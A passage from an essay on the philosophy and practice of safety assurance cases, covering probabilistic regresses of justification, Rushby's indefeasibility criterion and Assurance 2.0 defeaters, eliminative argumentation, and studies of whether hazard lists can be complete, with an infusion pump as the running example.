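Lewis's multiplication gives almost the same 89%, because the term he left out is tiny when *b* is tiny. Dennis Dieks suggests that Lewis was thinking only of chains in which that term can be ignored. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that Lewis had many chances to say so, and that this restriction would make his thesis cover far fewer cases. They are probably right about Lewis, but the term can be ignored in many of the arguments engineers write.

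The endless chain's value of 0.5 is no use to the engineer. It comes from setting both error rates, 1 − *a* and *b*, to 0.001. If *b* were 0.0001 instead, the endless chain would give about 0.09, but a ten-link chain from a foundation that is certain would still give 0.99. With the original values, the chain would need about 350 links before the foundation's influence fell by half, and no calibration record is that long.

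So where each claim depends almost entirely on the next, the foundations still matter, and an inspector has good reason to ask about the reference weights however far down the chain they are. A maker who wants the conclusion to depend less on them needs independent evidence for it. Suppose a count of motor turns also shows that the pump never ran too fast, so that the claim would still have a probability of 0.9 if the balance were wrong. This change at the top of a ten-link chain cuts the weight of the first standard from 0.98 to about 0.10, but only if nobody used the same balance to measure how much liquid each turn delivers.

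### The links need reasons too

The calculation takes *a* and *b* as known, but a sceptical inspector can ask where they came from. Richard Fumerton, a foundationalist, pressed this point by arguing that a person is justified in believing a claim because of a reason only if she is justified in believing both the reason and that the reason makes the claim probable. If every justification needs another, she faces endless chains of reasons that branch in infinitely many directions.

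Atkinson and Peijnenburg's first answer is that *a* and *b* come from experiment. A biologist can count how many daughters of mutant bacteria are mutants without knowing anything about the colony's first member. If someone questions the count, Atkinson and Peijnenburg treat *a* and *b* as claims with chains of their own and apply the rule of total probability to those as well, which turns the chain into a network. They show that, over a certain range of values, the network's probabilities still converge and its foundations still have less influence the further away they are.

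A foundationalist can reply that the measured values of *a* and *b* have become the new foundations. Atkinson and Peijnenburg don't dispute the word, but they say these values differ in kind from traditional basic beliefs. A traditional basic belief is a belief that something is true, whereas a conditional probability is how likely one thing is if another is true.

This changes what the pump's maker has to prove, but doesn't make it easier to prove. A laboratory needs records of many hundreds of calibrations to tell whether *a* is 0.999 or 0.99, and *b* is even harder to measure because few laboratories knowingly use a faulty weight. The main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures, though. If both kinds of error were ten times as common, the foundation would still have a weight of 0.82 after ten links.

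### Whether a probability is a justification

A chain can also give a claim a definite probability without justifying it. If *a* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.01, each reason doubles the chance of the claim it supports, but the endless chain gives the claim a probability of only about 1%. Atkinson and Peijnenburg accept this. They hold that a reason must raise the probability of what it justifies but that this isn't enough, and they say they don't know exactly what else is needed.

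Other critics say that calculating is different from giving reasons. Podlaskowski and Smith (2014), in *Probabilistic regresses and the availability problem for infinitism*, imagine Carl, who is brilliant at sums with conditional probabilities but can't understand some of the reasons the numbers belong to. He could work out the right probability for a belief and still not be justified in holding it. Atkinson and Peijnenburg agree about Carl, but they think that giving probable reasons involves some calculation, and that a person who understands a few reasons can use it to find out whether the rest could matter. *Infinite Epistemic Regresses and Internalism* (2014) argues that Atkinson and Peijnenburg have not addressed the traditional problem, because they do not accept all the assumptions behind it.

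*A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* raises a more damaging objection, that the endless series of reasons does not justify the conclusion. In its version of the bacteria example, *a* is 0.99 and *b* is 0.02, so the endless chain gives a probability of 2/3. But anyone who knows those two numbers can deduce the 2/3 by algebra, as in the four steps above, without relying on any belief about a particular ancestor. Someone who instead argued from daughter to mother to grandmother would still need a further reason at every step.

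This seems right, and Atkinson and Peijnenburg come close to it when they say that all the support in an endless chain comes from the conditional probabilities. They have refuted Lewis's claim that probability needs certainty, but they have not shown that anyone gains support by having endless reasons. The hospital's confidence in the balance has to come from finite records that show how reliable each calibration is and that the first standard was sound.

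## The demand that no objection be left standing

The pump's maker can't give endless reasons, but it could try to answer every objection that might change the inspector's mind. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) makes this the test of a good case. It calls a case "indefeasible" if no new information would lead its readers to stop believing it. A "defeater" is a claim that, if people believed it, would leave their original belief unjustified.

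The test gives anyone writing a bounded case a principled place to stop. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the consultancy Adelard, has worked with Rushby to build a method around it called Assurance 2.0. Their *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) uses indefeasibility as the "stopping condition" for both writing and reviewing a case. They hold that any lower standard leaves gaps that could hide a safety flaw.

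### The stopped clock and the stolen book

Rushby took the idea from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. Bertrand Russell's example of a stopped clock shows the problem with this definition. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes it is two o'clock. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and justified, yet few people would say she knows the time. Edmund Gettier published two cases of this kind in 1963, and few philosophers now accept the traditional definition.

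An engineer would say that Alice should have considered whether the clock was working. Some philosophers similarly repaired the definition of knowledge by requiring that the justification have no defeaters. "The clock has stopped" is a defeater for Alice's belief, so she doesn't know the time. One of these philosophers was Peter Klein, who proposed this in 1971 and later defended endless chains of reasons.

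The repair has its own difficulty. Suppose you see a man who looks just like Tom Grabit steal a library book. Unknown to you, Tom's mother claims that Tom is away and that his identical twin is in the library. If you heard this, you would have to give up your belief that Tom is the thief. But she has dementia, Tom has no twin, and he did steal the book. Her claim is a defeater, and the fact that she has dementia defeats it. So the definition has to allow defeaters that are themselves defeated. But the second defeater might have a defeater too, which looks like the start of another regress.

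Rushby differs from the philosophers here because he uses indefeasibility only as a standard for justification, while they want to define knowledge. Knowledge requires truth, and only an omniscient being could check that a belief is true. Much of the philosophers' work also concerns badly justified beliefs that happen to be true, which are no use to an engineer. Rushby's approach rules out Alice's lucky guess, but the regress of defeaters doesn't depend on luck, so an engineer can run into it as easily as a philosopher.

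### Deductive steps and side-claims

By 2020 Rushby was defending his once "radical" proposal for purely deductive reasoning steps as practical. The main device is the side-claim, an added premise stating why the subclaims of a step are enough. Each step in Assurance 2.0 then has the same form:

(side-claim AND all the subclaims) implies the claim above

The first version of the pump case needed no side-claim because it defined "safe enough" in terms of the hazards in the log. By that definition, a pump with an unlisted hazard could be safe enough and still hurt someone. Suppose the maker now claims to have dealt with every hazard, listed or not. The subclaims about overdose, underdose and infection guarantee this only if the log lists all the hazards and the maker has considered them both singly and in combination. The maker has to add this condition as a side-claim and support it, for example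 with evidence that a competent team used an accepted method of hazard analysis.

Other steps need different side-claims. If a system's three parts take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, the whole system responds within 10 milliseconds, provided the connections add no more than 1 millisecond. Some steps fail because the property doesn't carry over from the parts to the whole. An aeroplane isn't safe just because its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. Bloomfield and Rushby allow only five kinds of step, partly so that authors and reviewers know what sort of side-claim to expect.

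The conclusion of a deductive argument is only as good as its premises, which are plausible rather than certain. Many people who write about safety cases therefore see no point in insisting on deduction. Rushby reports that two groups of researchers say assurance arguments can't be deductive, because of complexity and uncertainty. He replies that managing both is the whole purpose of a case. An inductive step leaves room for a defeater, and its author has no rule for deciding how much room is acceptable. A deductive step requires its author to state and defend everything she relies on.

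The two sides can be describing the same amount of doubt. Suppose the maker is 95% sure that the hazard log is complete and has no other doubts. An inductivist would say that the three subclaims make it 95% likely that the pump is safe. Rushby would say that they guarantee the pump is safe, given a side-claim that is 95% likely to be true. His version doesn't reduce the doubt, but it is easier to review, which is a good reason to write cases his way. It includes the claim that no hazard is missing, which a reviewer can challenge, whereas the original diagram didn't indicate that a fourth hazard could be missing.

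In practice, the method is less strict than the principle. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, accept inductive steps where "strictly necessary", as long as the author acknowledges the gap. They also suggest marking an unfinished step with an unsupported side-claim, "something missing here", as a reminder to the team.

### Too little evidence and faulty evidence

Once the reasoning steps are deductive, the remaining uncertainty is about whether the evidence supports the lowest claims. Bloomfield and Rushby separate what someone measured from what the measurement means. For example, from the measurement "In 2,000 bench infusions, the balance never showed more than the set rate", the maker wants to conclude that the pump never delivers faster than the set rate.

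Their example of how this can go wrong comes from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engine, but planes with heavy engine damage had not returned. Abraham Wald therefore advised putting the armour where there were no holes. The count of holes was accurate, but treating it as a measure of where planes were most vulnerable would have wrongly favoured armouring the fuselage.

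Rushby distinguishes two kinds of defeater for evidence. One kind, the "graduated" defeater, is a matter of degree. Tests sample only some of the ways a pump can run, so they always leave some doubt, but testing 2,000 infusions leaves less doubt than testing ten. The maker can reduce the doubt by running more tests or adding a different kind of analysis, and has to judge how much testing and analysis is enough.

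A "noetic" defeater undermines the whole basis of the evidence. One example is a faulty "test oracle", the means of deciding whether a test has passed. Another is testing a different version of the software from the one the maker sells. In the pump case, the balance is part of the oracle. If it reads low, a pump that runs too fast will seem accurate, and another million infusions on the same balance won't reveal the error. Rushby requires the author to eliminate noetic defeaters and manage graduated ones.

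The distinction helps the maker decide when to stop adding tests and check the equipment. It is less clear for small faults. A balance that reads 0.1% low can't show that a pump never runs 0.1% too fast, but it can still show that it never runs 10% too fast.

### A doubt about the balance

In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer can attach a doubt to any part of the argument, even before she can say exactly what is wrong. An uninvestigated doubt counts as a defeater. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives rules for working out which claims a defeater affects. Under these rules, every claim is true, false or unsupported.

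- A claim that rests on other claims is true if its subclaims and side-claim are all true. Otherwise it is unsupported.
- If a defeater is true or unsupported, the claim it attacks is unsupported. If the defeater is false, it has no effect.
- An "exact" defeater states the precise opposite of the claim it attacks. If it is true, that claim is false, and if it is false, that claim is true.

A failed argument leaves a claim unsupported but does not show that it is false. For example, a pump can be safe even if the maker's case for its safety is bad.

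Suppose a reviewer notices that the balance's calibration certificate expired a month before the bench tests.

1. She attaches a defeater to the bench evidence: "The balance read low during the tests." Nobody has investigated it yet, but the claim about the delivered rate is now unsupported. So are the overdose subclaim and the top claim that the pump is safe enough.
2. The engineer investigates. If he found that the balance did read low, the maker would have to repeat the tests on a good one, and might then discover that the pump itself needed changing.
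3. He finds instead that a technician put a 500-gram check weight on the balance before and after each day's tests, and that it always displayed 500 grams. He attaches an exact defeater to the reviewer's claim: "The balance did not read low during the tests." The records support him, so her defeater is false and the top claim is true again.
4. She asks whether the check weight was too heavy, since a balance that read low could then have displayed 500 grams. Her new defeater makes the engineer's claim unsupported. This makes her original defeater unsupported instead of false, so the top claim is unsupported once more.
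5. A laboratory's records show that the check weight was within 5 milligrams of 500 grams. The engineer uses them to refute the new defeater, and the top claim is restored.

The team can keep the refuted defeaters in the file, so that a later reviewer with the same worry can see the answer.

These rules put the burden of proof on the maker. The engineer could not have answered the reviewer's defeater just by showing that her grounds for suspicion were weak, because even an unsupported defeater blocks the claim. He needed positive evidence that the balance was accurate. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn against answering a defeater with a bare denial, because denying the denial of a claim only restates the claim.

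The reviewer could go on to question the laboratory, but the answer would hardly matter. The check weight would have to weigh about 550 grams to hide an error of 10%, the smallest that would harm a patient. The maker can therefore accept this as a residual doubt, a known objection too small to change the decision.

Accepting a residual doubt also takes some justification. Bloomfield and Rushby ask the author to consider how likely she is to have misjudged the doubt and the worst that could happen if she has. If the resulting risk is significant, she must fix the problem. Ten minor risks might be acceptable when a hundred would not, so she must also show that their total is manageable. Some doubts, such as those raised by warnings about a program's coding style, are negligible however often they occur.

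### What the criterion promises

Rushby and Bloomfield have stated the criterion in several ways, and the wording affects which sense of "complete" it delivers.

| Wording | Where it appears | What a case that met it would be |
|---|---|---|
| No new information would make us withdraw our belief. | Rushby, strict version | Final |
| We cannot imagine any such information. | Rushby, "more realistic" version | Complete in coverage of the objections its authors can think of |
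| We are confident that no doubts remain that could change the decision. | Bloomfield and Rushby | Sufficient for a decision |

The strict version, taken literally, requires even more than finality, because misleading information can also change people's minds. If a ward sent the hospital a convincing but false report of an overdose, the hospital would be right to stop using the pump until someone had investigated, even if the pump were perfectly safe. The false report plays the same role as the testimony of Tom Grabit's mother. No safety case for a real pump could rule out every such report in advance.

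The version about imagination tests the authors as much as the pump, since a team that knows nothing about allergies will easily overlook an allergic reaction. Rushby proposes having several reviewers with different points of view search for defeaters. That makes the test harder to pass, but the result still depends on who the reviewers are.

The version about the decision is the most useful to the hospital. Under it, the maker can ignore tiny errors in a check weight. The maker must be confident, but can have good grounds for that confidence today even if it turns out to be wrong. A case can therefore meet this version and still need reopening later, as in the night-shift audit example. Someone writing an open-ended case could accept this version without changing her mind about anything.

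Published accounts of indefeasibility differ on how to treat unknown doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 manifesto says that a case is not indefeasible if there may be doubts its authors don't know about. There may always be such doubts, so no case would meet that standard. Their 2022 paper, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, asks only for confidence that no "credible" doubts remain. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that people may have less than full confidence even in an indefeasible case, because it may rest on a hazard analysis that nobody can declare perfect.

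The method does achieve structural completeness. Bloomfield and colleagues call an argument "closed" when it has no unsupported claims and no unanswered defeaters. Software can check this because it depends only on how the parts of the argument connect and on the verdicts people have recorded.

Rushby also says the approach works only for systems whose designers can know and list the possibilities in advance. He thinks they can do this for a conventional airliner, where they can make conservative choices. It is much harder for a self-driving car, because engineers may not be able to interpret its software and its surroundings include other drivers. For such systems, he suggests gathering some of the evidence and completing the argument while the system runs. The maker could not then finish a bounded case before putting the system into service.

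### Whether defeaters restart the regress

By the end of the dispute about the balance, the engineer was citing a laboratory's weights, as he did when the inspector kept asking him for reasons. The rules set no limit on further defeaters, but the maker has to answer only the objections that someone raises. The software that supports Assurance 2.0 treats each step as sound until a person attaches a defeater to it. The maker can also accept an objection that is too small to matter. The regress is therefore harmless to a maker who claims only to have answered every serious objection so far.

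Completeness becomes a problem again if an author claims that no serious objection remains. She then needs a side-claim that her list of doubts is complete, which people can also doubt. In their 2020 manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby face this problem in a worked example that uses probabilities supplied by experts. They list two doubts about the experts' figures, and the step would be deductive only if there were no others. Since they aren't sure of that, they add a third item called "other doubts" and leave the step inductive. This is honest, but nobody can investigate an objection with no content, so an author can only accept it or leave the case open.

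Rushby expects objections to become easier to dismiss as a case nears completion, because the case will already contain answers to most of them. He thinks this would also discourage reviewers from raising far-fetched ones. He gives no data, but objections that resemble earlier ones plausibly do become easier to dismiss. For example, a second question about the balance is quick to answer once the check-weight records are in the file, though those records would not help with the first question about allergies.

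### Arguing that the system is unsafe

Francis Bacon suggested in 1620 that people could establish a scientific theory by refuting all the reasons why it might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Ari Klein (not the philosopher Peter Klein) apply this idea to assurance cases in *Eliminative Induction*. In their method, now called eliminative argumentation, the maker starts from the claim that the pump is unsafe and tries to refute every reason for believing it. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt", so confidence rises as the maker removes doubts.

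The Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) distinguishes doubts about a claim, a piece of evidence and an inference. A report that a pump had given an overdose would contradict the claim that it never does. A suspicion that the balance read low is a doubt about the evidence. Someone who accepts the bench results but points out that pumps get knocked about on a ward is questioning the inference from bench to ward.

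The method's score is the number of objections removed out of the number identified. Suppose the pump's maker has identified ten objections and removed nine. If a new reviewer thinks of ten more, the score drops from nine out of ten to nine out of twenty, although the pump is the same and people now understand it better. A careless maker who thought of one objection and removed it would score one out of one. The score also gives a trivial objection as much weight as a fatal one. A team can use it to track how much of its list is left, but it isn't a probability that the pump is safe.

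Arguing in the negative still requires a complete list. Although one unrefuted reason is enough to show that the pump is unsafe, refuting three reasons shows that it is safe only if there isn't a fourth. The maker needed the same side-claim, that the list is complete, in the positive case.

The advantage may be psychological. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the software company asks its engineers to argue that a system is unsafe, so that their tendency to look for confirming evidence works in favour of safety. Engineers have also used this method on the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Bloomfield and colleagues support the method in Assurance 2.0 but prefer positive arguments, with defeaters to challenge them.

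### Catalogues and automated search

If a case is only as good as the search for objections, its authors need help with searching. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, looked for published defeaters from 2004 to 2024. Many papers contained partial assurance cases with no defeaters at all. The researchers ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, including some of their own work on small drones. Two of them independently labelled the defeaters, and the team agreed on seven categories:

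- logical fallacies
- conditions of use, such as stronger wind than expected
- invalid evidence
- missing or mistaken requirements
- weaknesses in the system's structure, such as having no backup transmitter
- deliberate attack
- uncertainty

A reviewer could use the list as prompts. She might check the balance under "invalid evidence" and the night shift under "conditions of use". Six arguments are a small basis for a general classification, though, and the researchers have not tested whether it helps people find more defeaters.

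The uncertainty category includes "unknown unknowns", with the example of an unforeseen phenomenon that makes a drone misidentify obstacles. As with "other doubts", an engineer can't refute this one because it gives them nothing specific to look for. Under the Assurance 2.0 rules, it would therefore leave the top claim unsupported for ever unless the maker accepted it as a residual doubt.

The same research group found that several defeaters in the literature amount to little more than "unless it doesn't work". In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form that requires people to be more specific. They drew 16 criteria for good documentation from 46 papers and organized the form by what, why, who, when, where and how. A card records the claim under attack, the assumptions behind the objection, the conditions that trigger it, the remedy and any remaining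 risk.

Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on a drone and on a circuit made of DNA. The drone's safety argument assumed that combining several sensors made it better at detecting other aircraft. Filling in the card revealed that badly calibrated sensors could reinforce one another's errors. The examples show that people can use the cards in very different fields, but there has been no user study. Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many easy objections and leaves out the hard ones to make its case look robust. Neither a well-designed card nor a score that counts objections can prevent this.

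Other researchers have used language models to suggest defeaters. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports two tests of this. In one, three reviewers assessed 171 generated defeaters. About 52% gave concrete information about what the problem was, where it lay in the argument and why it mattered. About 5% were beyond repair, for example because they were irrelevant or incoherent. In the other, eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases and added about 32% of its suggestions to those cases. They found it especially useful for checking their own first attempt.

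Viger argues that mistakes are less dangerous here than in other uses of language models, because a false objection creates needless doubt instead of false confidence. That is right about any single suggestion if an engineer reviews it. A long list of weak objections could still take up time the team needs for a serious one. The experiments date from 2024, and current models are much more capable, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a team could expect today.

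About 23% of the defeaters came only from the practitioners and about 30% only from the model, so a maker who relied on either alone would have missed many objections. Comparing the two lists could not show how many objections both had missed.

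## Whether a list of hazards can be known to be complete

Most safety cases rely on a step like the one in the pump case, where the pump is judged safe because the maker has dealt with every hazard. In *Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case*, Conlin, Brabazon and Lee (2003) complained that the safety reports of major industrial sites in Britain contained little argument outside the section that tries to identify every major accident. If that section misses one, the rest of the report is unlikely to make up for the omission.

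Rushby contrasts a list of hazards with a list of components. The pump's maker can list every component because it has the drawings and bought the parts. A reviewer can check that list by taking a pump apart, but she has nothing comparable to check the hazard log against. In the allergy case, the plastic was on the parts list, but the hazard also depended on some patients' immune systems, which are not in the drawings. Even the interactions between pairs of parts can be counted, since a pump with 200 parts has 19,900 pairs, but nobody can count the ways in which wards, nurses and patients might differ from what the maker expects.

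### Rushby's answer to "unknown unknowns"

An objector can therefore ask how anyone could know they had thought of all the "unknown unknowns". Rushby answers with a side-claim that the hazard log is complete. This claim rests on evidence about the hazard analysis, such as the method used, how diligently the team applied it and how well it has worked before.

This shifts the doubt from whether there is a fourth hazard to whether this search would have found it. The second question is easier to answer because people can study how similar searches turned out. Suppose makers had used the same method on 100 earlier pumps, and a serious unlisted hazard later came to light in eight of them. The maker could then be roughly 92% confident that the new log omits no serious hazard, provided that the new pump resembles the old ones and that the old ones have been in use long enough for their hazards to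 appear. That would help a hospital decide whether to buy the pump, but it would not prove that the log was complete.

Such evidence is often missing. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes seminars that introduced staff of the US nuclear regulator to STPA. An analyst using this method treats a system as a set of control loops and asks when each command could be unsafe, even if no part has failed. The staff considered what they would need if an applicant had no backup system of a different design and relied heavily on a claim to have found all significant hazards. They said they had no experience of using STPA in such cases, no criteria for judging the analysts' competence, and no criteria specific enough for judging the results.

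Thomas specializes in STPA, and the staff liked the method. They had used it to find real design flaws that teams using older methods had missed. But they could not yet say how to tell a good enough analysis from a poor one, which a reviewer of Rushby's side-claim must do.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reasonably argues that developers can't be highly certain they have found every significant risk unless they search systematically. But showing that a search was systematic is much easier than showing that it found everything. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a language model carried out an STPA that identified 15 hazards and 156 potentially unsafe control actions. Every action was linked to a hazard and had a constraint to prevent it. The chain is "closed by construction" because a program creates a slot for each combination and derives a constraint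 from it. This makes the analysis structurally complete, but the model could still have missed a hazard.

### Other things being equal

The philosopher Carl Hempel raised a similar problem about scientific laws in 1988. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature, but only if nobody has encased part of it in something rigid, nobody is hammering one end flat, and so on. Philosophers call these conditions provisos. If the list of provisos has no end, no finite statement of the law guarantees its conclusion, and Rushby's demand for deductive steps looks impossible to meet. Similarly, a pump delivers the set rate provided that the tubing has no kink, the drug bag isn't empty and nobody has fitted the wrong syringe, and an engineer could keep adding conditions.

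Other philosophers thought Hempel was mistaken. His student Frederick Suppe held that a theory describes how things would behave if nothing outside the theory affected them, so the law of expansion makes no claim about hammered bars. John Earman, John Roberts and Sheldon Smith argued in 2002 that the fundamental laws of physics have no exceptions. They said provisos arise when someone applies the laws to a particular object and has to state which forces act on it. These replies may solve the problem for physics, but they don't help the pump's maker. A safety case makes a claim about particular objects, in this case pumps on a ward where people do unexpected things to them.

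Rushby treats provisos in the same way as hazards. In his account, the writer of a safety case states the assumptions the argument needs and gives evidence that they are sufficient. Rushby accepts that nobody can be sure of having found them all "in the abstract", but he prefers a writer who says "this is where we make our stand" to one who says that there may be other conditions. As with hazards, the value of such a statement depends on the evidence about how the writer searched for the assumptions.

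The maker can also get evidence that the provisos hold without naming them. If 2,000 infusions on real wards all ran at the set rate, every condition that mattered must have held each time, including conditions that nobody had thought of. But the trial would provide little evidence about a condition that fails once in 100,000 infusions.

### What separate teams find

The direct way to test a hazard analysis method is to compare the hazards it lists with everything that goes wrong over the life of the system. That takes decades, so researchers usually compare methods with one another, as *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) points out.

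*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two ways of listing risks at a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two teams, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. One team spent two hours on SWIFT, a structured brainstorming method, and listed 61 risks. The other spent six hours on HFMEA, which examines how each step could fail, and listed 72.

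Fewer than half the risks on either list had even a partial match on the other. The HFMEA team gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks that it thought needed further analysis. None of these had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven, including recording the wrong dose, had no match at all. Neither team mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinic takes blood samples. Potts and colleagues had few participants and too little time for a full HFMEA, and the difference in hours between the workshops makes it hard to compare the methods fairly. But a hospital that had commissioned only one of the workshops would have received a list with many serious omissions.

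Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared predicted failures with reported incidents. Two teams at English hospitals had studied how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Each team listed 50 possible failures, and only 17 were on both lists. Three years of relevant incident reports contained 22 incidents, of which 13 were of kinds the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most common kind of incident in the reports. A consultant who read the results noticed that nobody had included the check for allergies. The teams could have found the missed doses by reading their own hospitals' records, so part of the problem was easy to fix.

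Students in Stuttgart did no better when Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared three methods in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. The 21 students, in three groups, analysed a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system, and each group used a different method on each system. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted the software safety requirements the students found, rather than hazards. On average, students using STPA found 44% of the requirements produced by any method. Those using FMEA, in which the analyst asks how each part could fail, found 33%. Those using fault tree analysis found 23%, and that method is particularly limited here because the analyst starts from a known hazard and works back to its causes. These figures may be too high, because the total excludes any requirement that every group missed.

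The most encouraging result comes from *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002), which compared how seven European teams of experts analysed the same ammonia store. The teams' accident scenarios differed substantially in detail, but all seven found the most important ones. It probably helped that ammonia is a familiar danger and that the teams shared plant documents and a site visit. The participants themselves decided which events were important, so the study couldn't reveal an important event that they had all missed.

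Teams that agreed a hazard existed still disagreed about how likely it was. Six of the teams estimated how often the arm that unloads ammonia trucks would break or come loose. Their answers ranged from about once in 270 years to about once in 6.7 million years.

### Estimating what nobody has listed

We can use two overlapping lists to estimate how many items are on neither. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and catch some more. If a third of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a third of the population. In the warfarin study, the HFMEA team found about 37% of the risks on the SWIFT list, counting partial matches as half. If it also found 37% of all the risks, the 72 it found would imply a total of about 195. Potts and colleagues used a slightly different formula and got 190. The two lists together contain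 about 110 different risks, so these estimates imply that both teams missed about 80.

The calculation assumes that the searches were independent and that all risks are equally easy to find. But both teams tend to notice the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. Both teams also worked from a diagram that left out the clinic's dealings with other services, where earlier investigations had found some of the most serious problems. The estimate of 80 therefore mainly covers risks that such a workshop could have found with more time.

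A log of events allows a different estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose a hospital has logged 5,000 events involving pumps, and 50 kinds of event appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is 50 divided by 5,000, or 1%.

Of the 5,000 events in the hospital's log, 50 are the only one of their kind. If we removed one event at random and treated it as the next to arrive, it would therefore have a 1% chance of looking new. If the hospital logs 100 events a month and each has that chance, the chance of at least one new kind within the month is 63%.

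The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The next event comes from the same mix as the logged ones. New software or a move to a children's ward would change the mix.
- Events are independent. One faulty batch of tubing could produce 30 reports of the same kind and make the log look more thorough than it is.
- The clerk sorts events in a sensible way. If he files every keying error under "wrong rate", fewer kinds will appear only once and the estimate will fall, although the ward is no safer.
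- Staff report all kinds of event equally well.

The last assumption often fails for the most serious hazards. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) draws on a voluntary reporting scheme for American aviation, and warns that the scheme's reports favour hazards that people noticed and survived. Catastrophes are therefore under-represented. The 1% figure also describes only how often something new will happen, not how severe it will be, which could range from a smudged label to a death.

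These estimates still give the hospital information that a claim of completeness does not. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), on the use of language models in analysing medical devices, similarly aims to improve coverage and show reviewers what uncertainty remains, without trying to prove that the list is complete.

### Unknown scenarios in driving standards

Developers of self-driving cars have had to formalize this approach, because nobody can list everything that might happen on a road. ISO 21448, an international standard, covers hazards that arise when no part of the car has failed. It classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers search for unknown hazardous scenarios, deal with the ones they find, and have to show that the risk from the rest is acceptably low.

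*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes how this works alongside UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles. ISO 21448 uses the term "triggering condition" for a situation in which the driving software fails to control a hazard as intended, such as when low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera. Developers can set a limit on the total risk, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour, and measure the vehicle's performance against it without knowing every triggering condition.

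UL 4600 gives developers long lists of prompts such as "Have you considered this?" It also requires them to track indicators that a claim in the safety case may be false. If the software loses track of pedestrians more often than the safety case allows, the developers can tell that something is wrong even if they don't yet know the cause. Wagner and Carlan, whose company advises makers of self-driving vehicles, admit that confidence in these indicators is low at launch because there is too little data. So developers have the weakest evidence about unknown scenarios when they decide whether to put the first cars on the road.

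Some of what is missing is a specification of safe behaviour rather than a scenario. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and Lawton (2019) use "semantic gap" to describe cases where developers lack the normal conditions for completely specifying what a system is meant to do. The pump's maker can require that the delivered rate never exceed the set rate, but a carmaker can't write an equally exact rule for how much room to give a child standing near the kerb. Developers could know about that scenario, test it thousands of times and still disagree about which results were hazardous.

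### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing added software called MCAS to its 737 MAX airliner to push the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. Faulty sensor readings activated it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Rushby notes that, as far as anyone knows, the software met its requirements. The mistakes were in the requirements, so even a complete list of software faults would not have included them.

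Boeing's list of hazards included unwanted activation of MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had rated this hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but did not simulate a faulty sensor. On the accident flights, a faulty sensor activated MCAS and also set off several other warnings, and the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

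Rushby says that Boeing apparently failed to apply the relevant guidelines with any diligence, and he wants assurance cases to expose such failures. His side-claim would have helped if a reviewer had asked what the simulator tests left out. A reviewer who asked only whether the list was complete could have found the hazard on it and looked no further.

### HAWK

HAWK was a method for signing digital documents that was meant to resist attack by quantum computers. Its designers had proposed it as a US standard, and experts reviewed it for two years without finding a serious weakness. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the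 method the next day, before anyone had put it into use.

Cryptographers have unusually good conditions for such a search, because the design is public, rivals want to break it, and anyone who succeeds can usually prove it. The two years of review were therefore better evidence than most hazard logs provide, and people had good reason to take HAWK seriously in June 2026. But the weakness was there throughout, and a new kind of searcher found it. That discovery also makes past human reviews of similar schemes weaker evidence that those schemes are secure.

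### What an unsuccessful search shows

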